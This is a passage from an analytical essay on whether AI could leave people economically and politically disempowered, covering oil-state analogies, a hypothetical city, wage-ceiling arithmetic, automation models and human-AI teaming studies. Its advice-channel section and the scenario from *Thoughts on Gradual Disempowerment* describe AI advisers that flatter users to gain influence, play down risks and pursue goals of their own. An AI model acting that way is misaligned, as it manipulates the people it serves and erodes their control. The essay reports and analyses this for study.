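Oil states fit the theory only in part. Drago and Laine cite 2019 research by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but countries that were already fairly democratic did not. Norway is the best-known exception. It had been a stable democracy since 1905, with honest officials and an attentive press, and it put its oil money into a fund now worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person.

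Autocracies have also differed in how well they provide for their people. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Between 1995 and 2014, both countries earned slightly more than $8,000 per person per year from natural resources, and each had kept the same ruler since the 1970s. In Oman, public services grew quickly, and deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained extremely poor while the president's circle kept the money. Eibl and Hertog explain the difference by arguing that rulers who faced a credible threat of revolt built welfare states to prevent it.

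Some people who use the oil-state analogy leave out this variation. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI use, lists Saudi Arabia and Oman among the oil states where most citizens "live in abject poverty", a claim that is hard to reconcile with what happened in Oman.

So oil money seems to remove one of rulers' reasons to care about their people, and how they then treat them depends on what other reasons they have. This is fairly good news for established democracies, which would already have courts, parties and newspapers in place when AI revenue arrived. Drago and Laine are less reassured, pointing out that few states are as well run as Norway. They also expect surveillance and cheap autonomous drones to make revolts much less threatening to rulers. And they note that oil states have a reason to develop their people's skills because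 oil runs out, an incentive that AI doesn't create because it won't run out.

But Norway still needs its people. About 70% of its revenue comes from sources other than oil, and Norwegians staff its ministries, courts and army. Oman needed soldiers and nurses too. Every oil state depended heavily on people, so the evidence covers only the first part of the change that Drago and Laine predict. We can't tell from it whether good institutions would survive in a state that needed nobody.

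### How a city might stop needing its residents

Imagine a city of 300,000 people with a budget of $1 billion a year. Residents pay $700 million of that through taxes on their homes, wages and shopping, and local businesses pay the other $300 million. The city employs 6,000 people.

The head of the permits office buys an AI system that approves a loft conversion in a day instead of six weeks, at a tenth of the cost. Residents are delighted, and other departments follow. After eight years the city is down to 500 employees. The workers it lost used to notice when a rule was hurting families and tell a councillor, and their threat to strike once made the mayor listen.

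Local employers have been doing the same thing for the same reasons. Residents earn and spend less, so their taxes fall to $200 million. The mayor replaces the lost revenue by attracting companies that run data centres and AI services. Businesses now pay $800 million, including $250 million from the largest AI operator.

The council then has $40 million to spend on either repairing schools or building an electrical substation that the largest operator wants. Ten years ago, good schools attracted families whose taxes helped repay the cost. Now a new family costs the city more than it pays, and if the operator leaves, the city can no longer afford the benefits that many residents live on. Even a councillor who cares only about those residents would have a good reason to vote for the substation.

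At the next election, residents choose a council that promises to undo these changes. The council has the legal power to do so, but rehiring 5,500 people at $90,000 each would cost about $500 million a year, half the budget. If it raises taxes on the operators to pay for this, they can move to another city. Nobody in this story broke the law or tried to take power, and every AI system did what its user asked.

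A national government could still tax AI operators at the same rate everywhere, so that moving within the country would save them nothing. The city's residents could also own shares in the operators and live on the dividends. As long as either remedy is realistic, the residents are dependent but not permanently disempowered. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that countries also compete for data centres, and that the operators will influence national politics.

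### Would voters stop it?

The simplest objection is that people would notice and resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes gradual scenarios, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, for describing a society that slides towards disaster without serious opposition. He points out that all the feedback loops in these scenarios make things worse, while real societies also have loops that counteract harm, because people interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight. He cites the historian Alex Roland's image of a new technology as opening a door that people decide whether to walk through. He expects AI's path to branch, reverse or jump, and thinks the expectation of superhuman AI alone could cause great upheaval before it arrives.

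This criticism is fair. In the city example, residents put up with eight years of layoffs before voting against them, which seems unlikely because people who lose their jobs tend to vote and protest well before they run out of influence. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* similarly argues that a slow process gives people years to study it and respond, which a sudden takeover may not.

Voters also protect people whose work the economy does not need, most obviously pensioners, whom politicians in most democracies fear. Mowshowitz, who otherwise agrees strongly with Kulveit and colleagues, doubts that representation depends much on who pays tax. But pensioners' situation differs from that of people in a society where hardly anyone's work matters. Pensioners live among workers whom the state still needs, and those workers have parents and expect to grow old themselves.

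Resistance may also fail. Jedlička shows that gradual scenarios leave out conflict, which makes any single forecast less likely, but the public does not reliably win conflicts. The outcome probably depends most on whether people act while they can still strike and the government still needs their taxes. In the city, that would mean objecting to the permits system when everybody still liked it.

### Would AI advisers warn people?

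Someone who distrusts voters might still trust AI to warn leaders. If AI systems do what their users want, a president or chief executive could ask one whether a plan would leave humans powerless, and drop the plan if the answer was yes. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* relies heavily on this argument. Only a few countries and companies lead in AI, so perhaps a few dozen people would need to agree on limits. They would deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier, and truthful AI could help them reach an agreement. The notes question whether any pressure could be strong enough to make these people knowingly bring about their own removal.

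The same notes also suggest that handing decisions to AI may not be bad, because humans are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and a well-aligned AI might get people more of what they want than they could get by deciding for themselves. The results may well be better, but empowerment also requires that people keep the final say, so they would need to be able to reverse the handover.

A warning only helps if somebody acts on it. Governments have had detailed scientific warnings about climate change for decades and have still moved slowly. Users may also not want the warning. If a person asks an AI not to question his business plan, an AI that stays quiet is doing what its user asks. Many of the most important systems will also work for organizations rather than individuals. An AI that follows a ministry's rules might recognize that the ministry was becoming unaccountable but not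 be allowed to help anyone change it.

David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, made a similar argument in an interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin. He thinks ordinary competition could produce a race to the bottom even if everyone's personal AI were perfectly loyal, just as countries have seen wars coming and failed to stop them. He also doubts that governments would let citizens have AI strong enough to organize an effective protest.

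People can lose influence by taking advice from an AI. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models a person who does this repeatedly. At each step, the person follows the advice at a rate ε and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. Messages that flatter or engage the person raise ε, by less and less as it approaches 1, and ε falls again when those messages stop. An AI with more influence over the person can achieve more, so it can use some of its influence to gain more influence.

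Suppose a person at first never follows an adviser's advice. Each month, the adviser's charm closes a tenth of the gap between how often the person follows the advice and 100%, while 2% of the existing reliance wears off. The person would be following the advice about 65% of the time after a year, and the figure would level off at about 83%, without the person ever having decided to hand over most of their choices.

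The model has an important limitation, stated in its description: it leaves out that people can use advice without obeying it. A driver whose navigation app suggests an odd turning may guess that there is traffic ahead and choose their own way around it. The adviser in the model also benefits from making people rely on it. An AI that truly served its user would encourage reliance only if the user wanted it, but many users might. People already choose apps that waste their time, and a company that sells advice earns more from customers who keep coming back.

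*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* uses this to make the strongest case it can for the view it criticizes. In its scenario, about 20 companies develop frontier models, and hundreds more adapt them for customers. Buyers prefer AIs that flatter them and play down distant risks. Some of these AIs also spend resources on pointless goals of their own, and people come to see this as harmless or even admirable. A sensible minority still buys truthful AI, but the others treat its warnings as insults, and the minority's share of the economy shrinks. The AI never tries to seize power, but it falls somewhat short of what its users would want on reflection. This shortfall might not last, since people could also set millions of AIs to work on better alignment.

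### Could people live on what they own?

Wiblin put it to Duvenaud that even if nobody works for a living, all the profit goes to humans if they own and operate every AI, so it is odd to say that humanity has lost its economic power. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* considers whether AIs could end up with some of the income instead. If AIs earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If AIs do earn wages, competition from endless copies could push those wages down to the cost of running them. If wages stayed higher than that, governments could tax AI earnings at more than half and give people the money.

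This seems to me the best of the replies, and it defeats the claim that humanity as a whole must become poor.

It does much less for people who own little. Most people could not live on their shares today, and an index fund covers only publicly traded companies. Ownership also depends on courts and police to enforce it, so people with capital still need a state that respects their claims.

Higher income also doesn't guarantee influence. A retired nurse with $200,000 in a fund might become ten times richer and still have no say in what the fund's companies do. Her power would have grown in absolute terms but might have almost vanished relative to that of others.

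The notes accept most of this. They conclude that without misaligned AI, a small group of owners, executives and officials would probably hold nearly all the power, and that this group would be very hard to remove. They also estimate that all humans losing power even though alignment is solved is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. This is one person's rough estimate, but it rests on the sound reasoning that the argument for losing influence is much stronger for people who own and run nothing than for those at the top.

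Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the institute Forethought, also takes seriously the possibility that power could become concentrated gradually. In a December 2025 interview with Qureshi, she described a small elite gaining de facto control over the world's political and economic decisions, and warned against looking only at deliberate power grabs such as military coups. Most people would still be replaced in this scenario, because the rulers would not need their consent, whether those rulers were humans or machines. The kind of ruler would still matter to them, since human rulers can quarrel, relent or die.

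### What openness would change

Openness affects the two sources of people's influence differently. It can help people steer institutions deliberately. In the imagined city, residents with a downloaded model could check the forecasts behind the substation, draft a rival budget and organize a campaign, and neither the government nor a company could switch off their copies. That would partly address Duvenaud's worry that governments will keep the best AI from their citizens. The city could also run its permits system on its own machines, so no supplier could extract concessions by threatening to shut the system down.

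But openness does not make institutions depend on people again. A free model can replace a permits clerk as well as an expensive model can, and will probably do so sooner because the city saves more by switching. Rival employers also all get it at the same time, which strengthens the competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

Mowshowitz goes further and says that handing out the weights of superhuman AI without any rules would definitely fail. He expects that many people would let their copies act on their own, and that competition among those copies would take control away from humans. He mostly asserts this, and the outcome would depend on how much compute the copies could get. Still, his objection applies to the world many supporters of openness hope for, in which everyone has the best AI.

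A resident with an excellent model might prove that the substation forecast was wrong and persuade the council to repair the schools. But the operator could then threaten to leave, which would cost the city $250 million a year in tax, compared with about $670 if the resident left.

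## Would people still earn a living if AI could do every job?

Zuckerberg thinks people would still earn a living because compute will always be finite. However intelligent an AI is, compute used for one purpose can't be used for another. If people can use AI to invent extremely valuable things, he argues, it will make more sense to use compute for that than for jobs people already do. So people would keep many of those jobs even if AI could do them better.

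Economists call this comparative advantage. *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (Smith, 2024) made the same case two years before Zuckerberg. Smith, an economics blogger, borrows a textbook example about a venture capitalist who types faster than his secretary. The venture capitalist still employs the secretary because time he spends typing is time he can't spend making deals.

Smith then puts AI in the venture capitalist's place. Suppose a unit of compute can provide either a medical appointment worth $1,000 or engineering work worth $2,000, while a human doctor provides an appointment worth $200. Using the compute for medicine would give up $2,000 of engineering to get $1,000 of medicine. So the human doctor sees the patient, even though the AI's appointment would be worth five times as much.

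Smith claims only that plentiful, well-paid work is possible. When he reposted the essay in 2026, he stressed that this outcome requires a limit on AI that doesn't apply to people. Compute is such a limit because human brains don't run on chips. People do need energy and land, so limits on those don't qualify.

The doctor in this example keeps her job, but we don't yet know how much it pays. *Why I'm worried about job loss* argues more generally that people can have a comparative advantage and still see their wages collapse.

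### The ceiling on wages

Suppose an employer can either hire a person for an hour or rent enough compute for an AI to do the same work equally well. Let h be the number of compute-hours the AI needs to do one hour of the person's work, and r the rent of one compute-hour. The AI then costs h × r. If the person asks for more than that, the employer will use the AI, so the hourly wage w has a ceiling:

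w ≤ h × r

In a hypothetical example, an AI needs two compute-hours to do an hour of a bookkeeper's work, and a compute-hour rents for $10, so the bookkeeper can earn at most $20 an hour. Later, better software cuts the AI's requirement to 0.2 compute-hours, while growing demand raises the rent to $30. Compute now costs three times as much, as one would expect from Zuckerberg's argument, but the most she can earn has fallen to $6 an hour.

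The same formula shows when Smith's doctor can keep her job without a pay cut. The AI needs a fifth of a unit of compute to provide $200 worth of medicine, and a unit costs $2,000 because engineers would pay that much for it. The ceiling on her pay is therefore $400, well above the $200 her work is worth. Suppose companies then build so many chips that the next-best use of a unit is worth only $800. The ceiling falls to $160, and she has to take a pay cut or lose the job, even though the AI is no better at medicine than before.

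The ceiling rises when r rises faster than h falls. The bookkeeper's AI now needs a tenth of the compute, so the rent would have to rise tenfold, to $100, to keep her ceiling at $20. That could happen if AI became ten times more efficient at everything, because each compute-hour would then do ten times as much work and firms might pay ten times as much for it. But extra work of the same kind is usually worth less and less, and high rents encourage companies to build more chips.

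Zuckerberg's argument is partly right, because the effect on wages depends on what AI gets better at. When AI gets better at inventing drugs, compute becomes more valuable and the ceiling on the bookkeeper's wage rises, but that ceiling falls when AI gets better at bookkeeping. He accepts that the transition will be much harder if the labs that focus on automating office work take the lead. But a model that reasons better will probably improve at both, so developers may not be able to choose invention over automation.

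h × r is the compute cost of a fixed AI workload, which Genewein and colleagues estimate will fall at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a ceiling of $20 would fall to $5 after one year and about two cents after five. The rate might not last once AI can do every job, because firms would then bid for enough compute to replace entire workforces.

At first, there might not be enough computing power for AI to do every job. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) cites estimates that all the world's computers can perform about 10²¹ operations a second and a human brain between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸. By those estimates, the world's computers match only 1,000 to 100,000 brains. An AI may need far fewer operations than a brain to do a given job, and the world keeps building computers, but the comparison makes it plausible that scarce computing power would protect many jobs in the first years.

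Smith and Restrepo disagree about the long run. Smith argues that a society with more AI is richer and therefore wants more from its AI, so the value of compute rises without limit. In Restrepo's model, the rent of compute settles at a constant level, because once machines can do everything essential, each additional chip adds the same amount to output. He also assumes that h eventually stops falling, so wages level off while the economy keeps growing. Smith gives a good reason to think that compute will never be free, but his argument also requires its rent to rise faster than h falls, which he doesn't show.

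### New tasks and full automation

In the past, people who lost work to machines found other work. A 2018 model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo describes a race between automation, which displaces workers from some tasks, and innovation, which creates new tasks for people. Automation also makes production cheaper, but wages can still fall if machines take over a task without improving much on the people who did it. Zuckerberg is counting on new tasks when he predicts one-person studios that design custom furniture and "personal biologists" who formulate treatments for individuals.

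In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) doubt that new jobs would involve really new tasks. They break work down into very small steps and observe that new jobs mostly recombine old steps. A prompt engineer, for example, decides what result is wanted, writes a request, reads the answer and judges whether to try again. People did all of these things before chatbots existed. An AI that could do every such step could also do the jobs people have yet to invent.

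One economic model ranks tasks by how much compute a machine needs to do them, and assumes that those needing the least are automated first. The tasks complement each other, as baking and delivery do for a bakery, so when machines do some of them cheaply, the remaining ones become more valuable. In the model, this raises wages at first. But displaced workers all move into the remaining tasks, until human work is no longer scarce and wages fall.

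Whether this happens depends on how many machines there are. In the model, one unit of capital does as much of an automated task as one unit of labour. If machines can do 80% of tasks, human work stays scarce as long as there is more than four times as much capital as labour. The threshold rises to 19 times at 95% and 99 times at 99%, and at 100% no amount of capital is enough. Short of full automation, then, wages depend on whether investment keeps up with automation.

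Korinek and Suh simulated four scenarios. By "AGI" they mean AI that can do every task people can do, including physical ones.

| Scenario | Automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | The share of tasks left to people shrinks by 1% a year. | They keep rising, and output grows by about 2% a year. |
| Baseline AGI | Machines can do everything within 20 years. | They rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete. |
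| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do everything within five years. | They collapse after about three years. |
| Bout of automation | Machines quickly take over many tasks, but a long tail of difficult ones remains. | They collapse, then start to recover around the ninth year. |

The last scenario is the closest to superhuman AI, which might still be unable to do physical work such as plumbing. Former accountants would move into plumbing and care work and drive down pay there. Wages would recover only after enough investment in machines had made workers scarce again in the jobs left to people. That would take nine years, which is longer than many people can wait.

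### Would workers as a group be better off?

Restrepo, who also sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, reaches a more optimistic conclusion about total wages. He divides work into bottlenecks, which are necessary for growth, and supplementary work, which is not. Producing energy is probably a bottleneck, while hospitality and crafts may be supplementary. As compute grows, AI takes over every bottleneck, because otherwise a fixed number of people would hold back the economy. It may leave much of the supplementary work to people, but only because they do it for less than the compute would cost.

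Labour's share of total income then falls towards zero, because wages stay roughly level while the income from compute keeps growing. But Restrepo also proves that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. He imagines a group of workers who could move to a zone without AI and produce what they produced before. In a competitive economy they would move if it paid better, so if they stay in the economy with AI, they must be earning at least as much as they would in the zone.

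This guarantee is weaker than it sounds because Restrepo compares full automation with no automation at all, as Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) note in *Discussion*, a response to him. Today's workers already use computers that make their work more valuable, so they could lose by moving from partial to full automation. In Korinek and Suh's model, with their parameters, the wage starts at about 1.4 and falls to 0.5, a loss of nearly two-thirds. The wage would also be 0.5 with no machines, so the guarantee could hold even if workers lost most of what they earn now.

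The guarantee also covers only the total, so individual workers could still lose pay. Restrepo expects a fairly smooth transition if compute is the main constraint, with workers moving gradually from one task to the next. If software is the constraint and firms have plenty of spare compute, a single breakthrough could automate the last task a radiologist is paid to do. Her pay would then drop suddenly to the cost of the compute that replaces her, while people whose jobs can't yet be automated might temporarily earn very high wages.

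### Could wages fall below the cost of food?

The proof fails if people and AI compete for something that nobody can make more of. Farmers who moved to a zone without AI would still need land, and a data centre operator might outbid them for it. Restrepo acknowledges this, but answers that wages and rents together would still rise. A tenant farmer receives only the wages, so a rise in the total would be little help.

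Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, builds his case on this problem. In his model, output Y depends on technology A, labour L, capital K and land W:

Y = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ × Wᶜ, where a + b + c = 1

AI that can do any job counts as additional labour. Suppose, for illustration, that a is 0.6, b is 0.3 and c is 0.1. If labour and capital both grow a hundredfold while land stays fixed, the wage falls by 37%, because each worker, human or artificial, has a hundredth as much land to work with. Technology would have to improve by 58% to offset this.

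Barnett thinks technological progress might keep wages up for many years, because AI would also speed up research. But he doesn't expect technology to improve forever. Growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. When progress slows, adding more AI lowers wages. If all workers are human, wages can't stay below the cost of food, because people would starve and labour would become scarce. But an AI needs only energy, and may need less of it than a person does for the same work, so wages could fall below what people need to live.

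He guesses that wages have roughly a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within a hundred. The argument about physical limits applies much more to the distant future than to 2045. For the nearer date, he relies mainly on the possibility that firms could multiply AIs faster than they could build factories and railways.

Korinek and Suh find a similar effect when they add a fixed resource that receives 10% of income. Even in their business-as-usual scenario, wages peak after about ten years. But this simulation leaves out general improvements in technology, which can offset the effect of a fixed resource. Such improvements have helped wages rise for two centuries even though the amount of land has stayed the same.

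Smith also takes the danger seriously, noting that horses' comparative advantage in pulling things did not save them when the land for their stables became more valuable for other uses. He expects governments to stop AI from taking the energy people need to live, but doubts they will have to, because chip factories are so expensive that energy may never be the main constraint on AI. Voters have an obvious interest in such a rule, but it is less likely to pass if they have lost their political influence by then.

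### Work that people want done by people

Some jobs might survive because customers care who does them. Thompson and colleagues give the example of athletes, since the value of a race comes partly from watching people struggle. Restrepo thinks compute can make up for most of what a machine lacks. He asks whether patients would insist on a human therapist if an AI matched the world's best, knew each patient perfectly and never got tired. In terms of the ceiling, he treats the human touch as a reason for a high h, while Thompson and colleagues think no amount of compute will replace some people.

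Society can also reserve some jobs for people. Korinek and Suh give priests and judges as examples, and find that enough such jobs could keep wages growing even after full automation becomes possible.

A mild preference for human work could matter a great deal. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), an essay by the economist Philip Trammell, measures satisfaction u from machine-made goods K and human services L like this:

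u = 10(1 − e⁻ᴷ) + (1 − e⁻ᴸ)

Machine-made goods can provide up to ten units of satisfaction, and human services only one. But people get tired of machine-made goods as these become plentiful. With one unit of each per person, about 9% of spending goes to human services. That share rises to about 52% if machine-made goods increase to five units. At ten units, people have all the cars and clothes they could want, and 99% of their spending goes to human services such as concerts and other people's company.

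Trammell doesn't expect this to happen. People may never tire of some things that machines provide, such as extra years of life. Beachfront land will stay scarce, and so will anything a company can sell as a monopoly. Some spending is also competitive. The tenant and landlord with their AI lawyers could each keep buying more legal work as long as the other did, and all that money would go to the owners of machines.

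He also points out that human services take up the customer's time. People spend more on films than on live theatre, and would pay to avoid sitting through most films. If machine-made entertainment became good enough, even a free human performance might struggle to find an audience. Arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1% of the American economy today, and the sector's wages make up less than 0.6%.

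This kind of work might also support only a few people. *On comparative advantage and AGI* notes that people still keep horses for pleasure, but far fewer than they kept before cars. A society might pay a few thousand musicians very well while millions of others found no audience. Labour's share of income could then stay high even if most workers could not earn a living.

### Income without wages

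Even if wages collapsed, people could live on other income. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *Life after work* that such income would make most people much better off under full automation. They founded Mechanize and so have a commercial interest in this being true, but they are right to distinguish wages from income. If machines raised output a hundredfold, a small share of the profits could support a person better than a full-time job does now.

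But most people own very little. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, puts it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and 42% own no shares.

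If income came only from capital, and everyone owned the same mix of assets, the Gini coefficient for income would rise to about 0.75. The highest recorded in any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel expect it to go higher still, because poorer people tend to have a larger share of their wealth in property. Property makes up about half the wealth of the poorest half of Americans, and a house isn't used to make chips or robots. Many of the fastest-growing AI companies are also private, so ordinary savers can't buy shares in them.

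In the past, investment tended to reduce inequality. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so when the rich bought more machines, the return on each machine fell and the workers who used them earned more. Trammell and Patel argue that this would stop if machines could work by themselves. People who saved more than others, and their heirs, could then keep getting richer relative to everyone else indefinitely.

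Poor countries would face the same problem. For about 75 years they have, on average, grown faster than rich ones, because imported equipment could make their workers much more productive. If machines don't need workers, a country with many people and little capital loses that advantage. A tax on capital could redistribute income within the United States, but it would not by itself send money to Malawi.

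### What a free model changes

In the calculations so far, the price of using AI has been just the cost of the compute it runs on. A company that keeps its weights private can charge more, which raises the most a person can earn for the same work. Suppose it charges $30 for work that takes $20 of compute. The bookkeeper can then earn up to $30 for that work before her employer would save money by using AI instead. If a competitor publishes the weights of an equally good model, any cloud company can offer it, and competition pushes both the price of AI and the most she can earn down towards $20.

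This can happen even if her employer never uses the free model. Suppose the free model is less efficient and needs $25 of compute to do the same work. The closed vendor can no longer charge more than $25 without losing customers, so the bookkeeper can't either.

She also gains from cheaper AI, because it lowers the prices of things firms make with it and she could use it to start her own business. Whether she gains overall depends mostly on how much of her income comes from work that AI can do, so a pensioner would benefit because she pays lower prices and has no wage to lose.

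Some of the markup would go to whoever owns the compute. When AI gets cheaper, more people use it, which increases demand for chips. If that raises the rent of a compute-hour from $10 to $12, the AI that replaces the bookkeeper costs $24 instead of $20. Of the $10 the vendor loses, employers keep $6 and chip owners get $4. Korinek and Suh expect compute to earn unusually high returns only until companies have built enough of it, though they warn this could take a long time.

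Meta would benefit from this shift through its planned compute auction. A company that earns money from data centres gains when free models increase the demand for them. Giving a model away can therefore be profitable, though this doesn't show that profit is Zuckerberg's reason for publishing models.

Openness can't prevent the wage collapse in the economic models of Korinek and Suh or of Restrepo, because these models already assume competitive markets in which nobody charges a markup for AI. Publishing weights would bring the real economy closer to those conditions, and probably sooner. But it would also remove one of the monopolies that Trammell lists among the things that could take income away from human work. How large these effects are depends on the size of the markups and on how far the best free model lags behind the best closed one.

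### What past automation can tell us

History supports the optimists. Smith says the median American earned about 50% more in 2022 than in 1974, after inflation. Zuckerberg says 90% of people were farmers before the industrial revolution, and their descendants found other things to do.

But wages rose over the past two centuries while machines still needed people. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour in the United States. That explains why wages rose along with investment, and why Trammell and Patel don't expect them to keep doing so under full automation. The history is therefore weak evidence about AI that does all of a person's job, though it is good evidence about AI that does only some of it.

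Even partial automation doesn't always help workers. Thompson and colleagues cite David Autor and Neil Thompson (2025), who found that wages have historically fallen when machines mainly took over workers' most expert tasks. If software does the difficult parts of bookkeeping, many more people can do the rest, and they compete for the same jobs. The effect on wages therefore depends on which of a worker's tasks AI can do, not just how many.

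Cost can also delay automation long after it becomes technically possible. Thompson and colleagues cite a 2024 study of tasks that computer vision could already do. It estimated that many of them would remain cheaper for people to do for decades, even if the cost of automating them halved every year. That finding may not apply to general models, which a firm can often use without building a system for each task.

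Evidence on the two parts of the ceiling points in different directions. Thompson and colleagues report that annual improvements in microprocessor performance fell from 52% around 2000 to 4% between 2015 and 2018, which would help keep compute scarce. Yet between 2014 and 2023, better algorithms improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in training compute would have. That figure is for training models, not running them, so it gives only a rough idea of how quickly h might fall.

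A job's pay should show when the job has reached the ceiling set by the price of compute. As long as AI can't fully replace bookkeepers, their wages should depend mainly on how many trained bookkeepers there are and how much work firms have for them. Once it can, their wages should start to follow the price of compute, and a shortage of bookkeepers would no longer raise their pay.

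## Do people working with AI still add to the result and still make the decisions?

The bookkeeper's employer could keep her on and give her an AI to work with. Many people who expect AI to empower workers have this combination in mind. It could empower her in two ways. She and the AI might do better work together than the AI does alone, or she might stay in charge of work that the AI could do just as well without her.

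A person working with an AI can add skill to the work, supply its goals, or do both. Someone who hires an architect, for example, adds nothing to the structural calculations but still decides what kind of house to live in. Researchers have mostly measured the skill people add, so there is less evidence on the goals they supply.

### Human and machine teams in chess

Chess has a long record of people working with machines that play better than they do. Garry Kasparov, then world champion, lost a match to IBM's Deep Blue computer in 1997. A year later he introduced a form of chess in which each player consults a chess program before choosing a move. Later "freestyle" tournaments allowed any mixture of people and programs, and players called the mixed teams centaurs. In 2005 two amateurs who were expert at using chess software won the first big freestyle tournament, ahead of grandmasters.

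The early teams were probably better than engines alone, but the evidence is mixed. Nickel (2014), a correspondence chess grandmaster who directs freestyle tournaments, writes in *The Freestyle Battle 2014* that results between 2005 and 2008 favoured the teams, although lone engines drew many games. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, a chess researcher used a later engine, Stockfish 4, to grade moves from the freestyle tournaments of those years and from computer-only events. Freestyle teams produced 85 of the 100 performances that matched Stockfish's moves most often, but their errors were slightly larger than the computers'.

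Nickel's 2014 tournament allows a more direct comparison, because players could choose in each round whether to play as a team or let an engine play alone. After 18 of the 29 rounds, teams had played lone engines 96 times, with 24 wins, 59 draws and 13 losses, or about 56% of the points. Teams had White more often, but correcting for that would lower their score only to about 54%. Still, if the two sides were equally strong, a gap this wide in 37 decisive games would occur by chance about one time in ten. Teams could also run several computers at once, an advantage unrelated to human judgment. They won four games, lost four and drew 22 against a private engine on unusually powerful hardware.

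By then, people contributed mostly by managing the chess engines. They decided which lines deserved longer analysis, compared engines that disagreed, and chose between moves that the engines rated equally. Nickel describes a game in which a player missed a winning queen move because he trusted his engines, which rated the position as drawn. In later tests, Stockfish took three minutes to find the win unaided, but about half a minute once someone had entered the first few moves.

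This contribution then faded. The Week in Chess' *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (2014) lists a human team as the winner, with 20.5 points from 29 games. Three years later an engine playing alone won a similar tournament, and the best team finished third.

One tournament is weak evidence, but correspondence chess shows a similar pattern. Its players take days over a move and may consult any engine. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023), a correspondence world champion, recalls beating the Russian champion in 2017 with a move he had thought of himself and then checked by computer. He says that neural-network engines have since made it very hard to win. He won two games in the world final, one through an opponent's clerical error and the other against a player who had apparently forfeited nearly all his games. The other 120 games produced only one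 ordinary win, according to The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022). By 2025, about 98% of games in many correspondence tournaments were draws, according to Nickel's *Not all draws are the same* (2025).

This is strong evidence that hardly anyone can now win by adding their own ideas to an engine's. It is only indirect evidence about people's value to a team, because every player has an engine and no engine competes alone. Chess may also exaggerate how quickly human help loses its value. If perfect play leads to a draw, near-perfect players can't improve their results, with or without help. Medical research is far from such a limit, so people may keep contributing there for longer.

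Software can now choose between chess programs, which used to be the human's job. Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) describes a system that combines up to ten versions of DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero, each trained for a different strategy. When one version gets stuck, the system switches to another, and the combined system plays better than AlphaZero alone.

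### Experiments with people and AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone, and the two together. On average, the combination beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (a unit based on how much results vary between participants) but fell 0.23 standard deviations short of whichever was better alone. An organization would usually have done better on these tasks by using only the stronger of the two.

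The result depended heavily on which of them was stronger. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own, by 0.54. One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks and found both patterns:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in pictures | 81% correct | 73% | 90% |
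| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% correct | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust the AI, while people who are bad at it overrule the AI at the wrong times. In more than 95% of the systems they studied, the person saw the AI's answer and then made the final decision.

A little arithmetic shows why even a skilled person eventually stops helping. A review is either fake or genuine, so overruling a wrong answer fixes it and overruling a right one spoils it. Let p be the share of answers the AI gets right, c the share of its errors that the person catches, and s the share of its right answers that she spoils:

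accuracy together = p + c(1 − p) − s × p

Suppose a person checking an AI's answers corrects 80% of its errors and spoils 5% of its right answers. If the AI is right 73% of the time, they reach about 91% together. If it is right 99% of the time, they reach about 95%, which is worse than the AI alone. She starts to make the result worse once the AI is right more than about 94% of the time, because it then makes so few errors that she spoils more right answers than she corrects wrong ones. This assumes she still catches 80% of the errors. In practice she would probably catch a smaller share, since the errors that remain in a very good AI tend to be the hard ones.

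Some hoped that generative AI, which writes text or makes images, would work better with people. In the 2024 analysis, combining people with AI hurt performance on tasks where people chose between fixed options but seemed to improve it on tasks where they created something. That improvement was based on only 34 measurements, too few to distinguish it from zero.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) has since repeated the exercise for generative AI, using 420 papers. People working with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but again did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.35. Only 171 of the 1,955 measurements allow the second comparison, because most experimenters never tested the AI by itself. AI agents also searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage. Since peer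 review takes time, many of these experiments probably used models weaker than today's. Stronger models would outperform people on more tasks, and on such tasks adding a person to the AI tends to lower the score.

Dividing up the work may avoid some of this loss. In the newer analysis, combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. This is a correlation, and only three of the experiments in the 2024 analysis had assigned parts in advance. But the pattern makes sense if the loss comes from asking people to redo decisions that the AI has already made better.

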